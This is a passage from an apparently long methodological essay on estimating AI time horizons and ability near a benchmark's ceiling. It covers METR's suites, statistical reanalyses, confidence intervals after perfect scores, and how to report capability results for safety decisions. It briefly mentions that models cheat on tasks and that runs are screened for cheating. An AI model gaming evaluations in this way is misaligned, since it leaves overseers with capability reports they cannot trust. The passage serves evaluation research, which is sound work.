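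Although the estimates for all five newer models rose, the sizes of the increases are slight evidence that the old suite overestimated models near its ceiling rather than underestimating them. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearest the ceiling, which would have affected it most. Its estimate rose by only 11 percent, compared with an average of about 26 percent for the other four, so it fell by about 12 percent relative to theirs. That difference is far too small to rely on with intervals this wide.

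The new suite narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from both ends. The upper limit fell from 21 hours to 12, or about 0.8 doublings, and the lower limit rose from 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes, or about 0.6 doublings. The old estimate had been reasonably well placed within its range, and its main problem was that the range was too wide.

At the same time, METR added 73 tasks and moved to new software for running them. It also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, often because they were confusing or easy to cheat on. On the old tasks, the new software and random variation between runs changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 270 and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. In results from the new software alone, the larger suite raised the estimate by 19 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 55 percent for o3 and 2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the increase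 still doesn't grow with the model's strength.

A ceiling effect can't explain why the estimates for GPT-4 fell, since its horizon was under 10 minutes. One possible explanation is that difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found, so a small change in the mix of tasks can move the 50 percent point a long way. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The changes also steepened the trend, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

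The two suites also share 155 tasks, some of them in revised form, so an error in those tasks' listed lengths could affect both estimates in the same way. The lengths of the long tasks are less reliable in the new suite, where METR had measured human times for only 5 of 31, compared with 6 of 14 in the old one.

### The November 2026 suite

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The suite that METR introduced in November has much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months.

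Those figures allow a rough check on the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which was near the old ceiling when METR first measured it in February. If a working week is 40 hours and the trend is smooth, a model released six months before GPT-6 Astra should have a horizon of about 12.6 hours, and one released nine months before it about 7.1 hours. That range includes both METR's original estimate of 12 hours and the 7 to 8 hours it got after correcting for noise in the task lengths. The trend line is too imprecise to show which estimate is better, and a particular model can be well above or below it. Running Claude Opus 4.6 on the long tasks would be a much better check, because its failures there would show how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer than 12 hours.

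Longer tasks also bring back the problem of uncertain lengths, because timing a week-long task is expensive. If the listed length is wrong by a factor of 4, an AI that passes a task listed at 40 hours has actually done either 10 or 160 hours of work.

The new suite also includes more open-ended tasks, on which models do much worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. On the same kind of task, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

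OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how large the gap is. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35 percent of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of those two ranges puts the 50 percent horizon at about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March, when the success rates were 23 and 13 percent, gives about 50 minutes.

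The horizon is about 2.2 hours on OpenAI's research work and around a week on METR's suite, although the two figures may not be for the same model. This nearly twentyfold difference is larger than any correction to the curve. It comes mostly from the choice of tasks, since METR's are self-contained and automatically checkable, and much of OpenAI's work is neither. Anyone who uses METR's horizon to judge how well AI does research in practice will overestimate AI's ability, even if METR has measured its own suite perfectly. Success rates within OpenAI's work also range from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some kinds of code, so the 2.2-hour figure is an average over very different jobs.

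### Splines and item response theory

Nguyen and Fithian approached the problem from the other end in October 2026, keeping METR's results and changing the statistics. They started from the version of METR's curve that gives every AI the same slope, and dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In their simpler version, the log-odds that AI j passes a task of length t are

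α_j − β f(log₂ t)

Here α_j is the AI's ability, and f is a spline, a smooth curve built from short pieces. The curve can rise quickly in one place and slowly in another, but it never decreases. All the AIs share one f.

The fuller version is an item response model. It replaces f(log₂ t) with a separate difficulty for each task, made up of three parts:

θ_i = f(log₂ t_i) + (family effect) + (task effect)

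The family effect allows similar tasks to be hard or easy together, and the task effect allows a task to be harder or easier than its length suggests. The model also allows repeated attempts at one task to have similar results. Nguyen and Fithian get an AI's success rate on a new task of a given length by averaging over all the difficulties such a task might have.

They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both versions beat the common-slope curve on all 12 measures, which combine four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. But most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which lie in or near the flat region. For the strongest AIs, the three curves nearly coincide.

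For those AIs, the reanalysis supports the common slope, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 8.4 hours instead of 12, and finds little reason for a further correction in either direction. But better performance on held-out tasks can't show that a method is right about lengths for which there are no tasks. For example, one of the scoring rules judges the 50 percent horizon directly, penalising an estimate for every failure on a shorter task and every pass on a longer one. If the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours, estimates of 40 hours and 400 hours get the same score.

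Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may rise more slowly or more quickly on tasks longer than those METR had. This matters most for upper limits. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, about 1.1 doublings beyond the longest task. If each doubling beyond 30 hours added only half as much difficulty as before, the same ability would correspond to about 145 hours, and if each added twice as much, to about 45 hours.

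They also found that their estimates of ability, α_j, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly once rescaled (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore rank models well by ability even where its figures in hours are wrong.

### The human times

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler published another reanalysis, which kept the curve but examined the human task times. METR treats each of these times as exact. ErnestScribbler instead carried three sources of uncertainty through to the horizons: failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks that nobody had completed.

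Random error in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14 percent. A systematic error would matter much more. If all the times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. For an estimate of 12 hours, the true value could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

A made-up example shows why counting failed attempts leads to the increase of 28 to 47 percent. One person finishes a task in 2 hours, while two others give up after 6. METR's method lists the task at 2 hours, but the other two would have needed more than 6 hours each, so 2 hours is probably too short for a typical person. If the same range applied to METR's noise-corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate would rise to between 9.8 and 11.2 hours, cancelling most of the correction.

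METR believes that many of the failures had little to do with the task. If so, counting every failure in this way goes too far. METR also notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it hired, so using their times would shorten the horizons. METR thinks different conventions of this kind could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25.

Most of these errors have little to do with the ceiling. If every task really takes people 40 percent longer than its listed time, every AI's true horizon is 40 percent longer than its estimate, and the ratio between a strong AI's horizon and a weak one's stays the same. Consistent with this, ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

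One exception may be that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR. The listed times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for short tasks, making the measured horizons of the strongest AIs too low and the measured doubling time too long. Unlike a general misjudgment of human speed, this error would grow as AIs approach the benchmark's ceiling.

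### Removing the hardest tasks on purpose

A more direct test would create a ceiling artificially. An evaluator would take an AI whose horizon is well within the range the suite covers, remove the hardest tasks, estimate the horizon again, and compare it with the estimate from the full suite.

METR has published its data and analysis code, so an evaluator could test whether a low ceiling tends to lengthen or shorten estimated horizons without any new runs. The test would recreate the situation of Claude Opus 4.6, whose longest task was about 2.5 times its estimated horizon, for every AI in the middle of the range. For o3, which has a horizon of about 2 hours, this would mean removing every task over 5 hours, then thinning out the longest remaining tasks until o3 has as few of them as Claude Opus 4.6 had. The average change in horizon across these AIs would show which way the error tends to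 run. Repeating the test with each method (free slopes, a common slope and an allowance for slips) would show which is least affected.

In the 60-task example, with the 1-minute failure and a free slope, the estimated horizon is 19.3 hours when the suite includes the 64-hour tasks and 100 hours when it doesn't. The shortened suite overestimates the horizon by a factor of about five.

The error can also go the other way. Take the original record, without the 1-minute failure, and suppose the AI passes five of the ten 64-hour tasks instead of one. The full suite then gives a horizon of 44 hours, while the shortened one still gives 20.1. An evaluator who has only the shortened suite sees the same 60 results whether the AI would pass one of the longer tasks or five, and so can't distinguish the two cases with any estimator. For the same reason, a test on older AIs can measure how a method behaves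 under a low ceiling, but the result applies to the newest AI only if that AI's success rate falls with task length roughly as theirs did.

With a simulation, the evaluator doesn't have to treat the full suite's estimate as the truth. The evaluator chooses an AI's true horizon and slope, generates passes and failures, adds realistic errors to the task lengths, and estimates the horizon from tasks below some ceiling. After many repetitions, the average error shows the direction of the bias, and the share of intervals that contain the true horizon shows whether the intervals are wide enough. The simulation should include slips, related tasks and repeated attempts with similar results, because one that follows METR's formula exactly would leave out most of the suspected causes of bias.

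Nobody seems to have published either test for METR's time horizons, although several studies come close. METR's January retest compared a suite with fewer long tasks to one with more, but it also changed many other tasks. Its March analysis capped the listed lengths at 8 hours but kept the tasks in the suite. The October study of transcripts hid harder items and checked its predictions against them, but it was testing a judge that reads solutions. Sinharay and Choi simulated test-takers of known ability, but they were testing estimators used in examinations. METR's noise simulations started from real results, for which nobody knows the true horizon.

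## How to report a result near the ceiling

Until someone runs those tests, evaluators have to report near-perfect scores without knowing whether their estimates are more likely to be too high or too low. They can still report how uncertain the estimates are, but two of the most common methods give an uncertainty of zero after a perfect score.

### Intervals with no width

The textbook 95 percent interval for a pass rate is

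p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the share of items passed and n is the number of items. It relies on the normal approximation, the assumption that scores on repeated tests would follow a bell curve. After 40 passes in 40, p̂ is 1, so the square root is 0 and the interval runs from 100 percent to 100 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools.

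The plain bootstrap draws 40 results at random, with replacement, from the 40 observed. If all 40 are passes, every resample is a perfect score, so the interval again has no width.

Dropping from 40 passes out of 40 to 39 changes the bootstrap interval from zero width to one with no upper limit. With 39 passes, the single failure is missing from 36 percent of the resamples, since (39/40)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36, and each of those gives an infinite ability estimate. The 95 percent interval for θ therefore runs from about 2.5 to infinity, and its upper end stays infinite until the model has failed at least four items.

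Several other methods give sensible lower limits after a perfect score. The exact interval includes every pass rate that gives at least a 2.5 percent chance of scoring as high as the observed result and at least a 2.5 percent chance of scoring as low. Wilson's interval uses the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate pass rate instead of the observed one. For a perfect score on n items, its lower limit is n/(n + 1.96²).

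A profile-likelihood interval contains every ability at which the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum. If the curve's slope is also unknown, the evaluator refits it at each candidate ability. A Bayesian interval is the middle 95 percent of the posterior, here with a uniform prior on pass rates from 0 to 100 percent.

| Method | Pass rate after 40 of 40 | Ability θ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation or bootstrap | 100% only | infinite |
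| Exact | 91.2% to 100% | 2.34 or more |
| Wilson | 91.2% to 100% | 2.34 or more |
| Profile likelihood | 95.3% to 100% | 3.01 or more |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 91.4% to 99.94% | 2.36 to 7.39 |

The exact lower limit here is 2.34, lower than the 2.55 calculated earlier, because a two-sided interval sets aside half of its 5 percent error for an upper limit. A perfect score gives no upper limit, so the evaluator may as well use the whole 5 percent at the lower end and report 2.55.

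The Bayesian interval does have an upper limit, 7.39, but that number comes from the prior. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the posterior, so it always leaves out the top 2.5 percent, even when a pass rate of 100 percent fits the results best. An interval made of the most probable pass rates would instead run from 93 to 100 percent.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to measure the coverage of all these methods except profile likelihood. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100 percent and generated 200 sets of results for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true pass rate too rarely. Even with 100 items, the normal approximation's 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. Wilson's and the Bayesian intervals came close to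 their stated coverage, and the exact interval was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one.

That recommendation is sound for scores in general, but the simulation provides little evidence about scores near the ceiling. A model at θ = 4 passes 98.2 percent of the items in the 40-item example, and fewer than 2 percent of the simulated pass rates were that high. The Bayesian method also used the same uniform prior that generated the pass rates, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When the researchers generated the pass rates differently, including for models expected to do well, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as the normal approximation's, which is a low standard near the ceiling.

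For the 40-item test, the coverage at each ability follows directly from the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and more failures:

| True ability θ | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Profile likelihood | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 96% | 99% | 85% | 96% |
| 4 | 52% | 96% | 99% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 24% | 97% | 99.8% | 97% | 97% |
| 5.5 | 15% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| 8 | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0% |

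Coverage of both the Wilson and Bayesian intervals drops to 85 percent at θ = 5.5, because a model of that ability has about a 15 percent chance of failing at least one item, and a single failure pulls the upper limit below 5.5. The Bayesian interval never contains θ = 8. The profile likelihood interval has low coverage at θ = 3 because it excludes that ability after a perfect score, which such a model gets 14 percent of the time.

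Only the exact interval has at least its nominal coverage at every ability. It is also wider, which makes Wilson's interval a better choice in the middle of the scale. Near the ceiling, the extra width is worth accepting because an interval that wrongly excludes high abilities could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

None of these intervals allows for related tasks. The usual correction for families of tasks adds up products of the differences between individual results and the average, and after a perfect score all of those differences are zero. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the only method with the right coverage for related questions was a Bayesian model in which each family has its own pass rate. These rates vary around an average p, and a parameter d controls how closely they cluster. With d = 1, two results from the same family have a correlation of 0.5,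 and the chance of passing all five tasks in a family is

p(p + 1)(p + 2)(p + 3)(p + 4)/120

If the 40 items come from eight such families, the chance of a perfect score is the eighth power of this probability. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives p ≈ 0.845, or a lower limit on θ of about 1.7, compared with 2.55 for independent items. The rougher correction used earlier gave 1.4. The evaluator still has to take d from other models' results.

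### Reporting "at least X"

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. If a patient is still alive when a medical study ends, for instance, the researchers record that the patient survived at least that long. An evaluator can likewise report that θ is at least 2.55, with 95 percent confidence, and give no central estimate.

Reporting a lower bound is most useful when other people will combine the result with later ones. Suppose three models released six months apart have true time horizons of 8, 16 and 32 hours, and a task suite can't measure anything above 16 hours. An analyst who records the last model as 16 hours and fits a straight line to the logarithms will find a doubling time of 12 months, twice the true value of 6. If the evaluator had reported "at least 16 hours", the analyst could have used the probability that a model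 on the trend line would exceed 16 hours when fitting the line. A 6-month doubling time would then fit the data well, though the data couldn't rule out a faster one.

Reporting only a lower limit discards information when the model has failed some of the hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a central estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Reporting only "at least 5.3 hours" would leave out the evidence that 12 hours was a better estimate than 60. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was also about 5.3 hours (320 minutes), so a chart that mixed lower limits with central estimates would show no progress between the two models.

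A lower limit can also sound more reassuring than it is. A developer could choose an easy test, report that the model's ability is at least 2.55, and let readers assume that the ability is well below a threshold of 4. The report therefore has to state that the result gives no upper limit.

### What METR's interval leaves out

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That limit is about half the length of the longest tasks in the suite, which is reasonable because an evaluator needs tasks on both sides of a 50 percent horizon to locate it. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was just under the limit, but the top of its interval was 66 hours, about four times the limit. That figure is better read as a sign that the suite couldn't set a useful upper bound on the model's horizon than as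 a measured bound.

METR (2026) explained in January that its confidence intervals describe how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The intervals don't account for the choice of curve or the noise in the human times. METR found in March that both could have inflated the figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

Listing these errors separately, with a size for each, is more useful than combining them into one wider interval, because a single interval doesn't show which part of the uncertainty would shrink with more tasks and which would need better human timings. Combining METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 with ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the human times, treated as one standard deviation, gives roughly 2 to 130 hours. That range is probably too wide, since errors in different people's times should partly cancel out.

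### The contents of a report

Before testing, the evaluator should state the range of abilities that the test can measure. One way to set the range is to choose the largest standard error at which an estimate would still be useful. On the 40-item test, a standard error of 0.5 requires 4 units of Fisher information, so 40P(1 − P) has to be at least 4, and the range runs from about −2.06 to 2.06. Fixing the range in advance prevents the evaluator from adjusting it later to keep an attractive estimate or discard an alarming one. METR's 16-hour notice was a good warning, but it would have been more convincing if METR had issued it before seeing the result that prompted it.

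The report should also say whether the capability threshold lies inside the range the test can measure. A threshold of 4 lies outside it, so a low score on this test could rule out the dangerous capability, but a high score couldn't show how close the model was to the threshold.

Readers then need to know how many tasks still distinguish between models, and the number of passes and attempts at each level of difficulty. Reporting success rates for each range of task lengths, as OpenAI has done, avoids extrapolating a curve and lets readers fit their own. Counts matter as much as percentages because a success rate of 35 percent could mean 7 tasks out of 20, with an exact confidence interval from 15 to 59 percent, or 350 out of 1,000, with an interval from 32 to 38 percent.

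A report should give the lower and upper limits of a capability estimate separately, because passes on hard tasks support the lower limit and failures support the upper one. If the upper limit depends on one or two failures, the report should identify them. If the results don't establish an upper limit, the report should list it as "none" rather than give the upper end of the prior.

The evaluator should also show how the result changes under several priors and, where relevant, several curves. For 40 passes in 40, the differences are considerable:

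| Prior | 5% chance that θ is below | Median | 5% chance that θ is above | Chance that θ > 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, SD 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| Normal, mean 0, SD 2 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 48% |
| Uniform in pass rate | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 52% |
| Jeffreys | 3.0 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 77% |

The lower figures differ by about 1 logit and the upper ones by about 6. The last column matters most for a safety decision. With the 4.8 percent cutoff from the earlier example, every prior except the narrowest would justify stronger safeguards, so the decision depends on whether anyone can defend the narrowest prior for a new model. The evaluator should choose the list of priors before seeing the score, because it is easy to find a list afterwards that gives the preferred answer.

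Jo and Wilson propose a similar exercise in their "Evaluation Card", a short form on which evaluators state what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, and which sources of variation they held fixed. They also ask for robustness checks under other theories of capability. In their experiment with seven open models, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower ability estimate on one of them, because its questions were easier. Social reasoning scores also differed markedly between two theories that split ability into separate skills, because only one of them allowed for failures caused by a lack of world knowledge.

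Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as suites add longer tasks. A plot of the individual tasks around the fitted curve lets readers see, for example, whether a 12-hour horizon comes from many failures on long tasks or from a shallow slope. Kinniment and colleagues did something similar in November, including a section of robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

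The evaluator should explain the remaining failures and check the passes just as carefully. METR launches about 1,000 runs for each model and uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to look for cheating. Several people examine the suspicious runs before METR settles the scores. After a perfect score, such a check can only lower the estimate. If reviewers found that one of the 40 passes came from cheating and counted it as a failure, the lower limit on θ would fall from 2.55 to 2.06.

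A simulation of the kind described earlier, with some true abilities above the threshold, shows whether the reported limits hold as often as their confidence level implies. If the simulation left out the correlations between tasks, the limits would look more reliable than they are. For example, if the 40 items come from eight families with a correlation of 0.5, a model just below the supposed limit of 2.55 would get a perfect score 26 percent of the time, so the 95 percent limit would be right for that model only 74 percent of the time. Simulations like this take very few resources compared with running the tests.

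### A report on 40 passes

A report on the 40-item example could be as short as this, assuming that the items come from eight families of five:

> The model passed all 40 items. Before testing, the evaluators set the measurable range at θ = −2 to 2, and the capability threshold is θ = 4. The result lies above the measurable range, and no item was hard enough to distinguish between models that could plausibly have produced this score. The 95 percent lower limit on θ is 1.7 if results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, and 2.55 if all items are independent. There is no upper limit. In simulations with independent items, the limit of 2.55 was correct at least 95 percent of the time at every ability tested. With related items, its coverage fell as low as 74 percent, so readers should rely on the limit of 1.7. If the items are independent, the probability that the model is above the threshold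 is 1.7 percent under a narrow prior based on older models, and 48 to 77 percent under three wider priors. The evaluators chose all four priors before testing. Two reviewers read all 40 transcripts and found no cheating. This test does not rule out the dangerous capability. The most useful next step would be to test harder items, with difficulties from 3 to 6.

The report contains no single estimate of ability. Some readers will consider that a serious omission.

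### Whether to publish a central estimate

One argument for publishing a point estimate is that readers will otherwise make up their own, and they know the data less well than the evaluator does. Given only METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a reader might take the midpoint, about 36 hours, or the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 19. Both are well above METR's estimate of 12 hours, and even further above the 7 or 8 hours it got after correcting for noise.

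Forecasters also need a starting point. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance of 15 to 40 hours. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra thought the January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. Cotra gave the full interval and did not take the 12 hours literally, but still treated the result as evidence of faster progress. That was reasonable, since a noisy estimate well above expectations should move a forecast somewhat.

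Critics of central estimates worry about less careful readers, who can easily remember and repeat a point on a chart but usually lose its interval. According to The Indian Express, AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, hoping to continue the upward trend on METR's chart. Newsroom America reports MIT Technology Review's view that people had often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures were complicated.

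Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. Some of those forecasts imply that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. But that gap is a weak reason to withhold central estimates, because a wide interval for performance on METR's tasks would also mislead forecasters about real research.

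A reasonable compromise is to publish a central estimate when the result lies inside the measurable range, and to lead with "at least X" when it lies above that range. The evaluator can still follow "at least X" with a median under each prior, as in the table above, and label each one as a judgment that depends on the prior. A forecaster who saw medians of 2.7, 3.9, 4.1 and 5.2 side by side would be less likely to mistake any of them for a measurement.

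Forecasters should project the whole interval forward. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so a forecast starting from 12 hours reaches 96 hours, or a little over two working weeks. Starting from the ends of METR's interval instead gives a range from one working week to about three months, before accounting for uncertainty in the trend.
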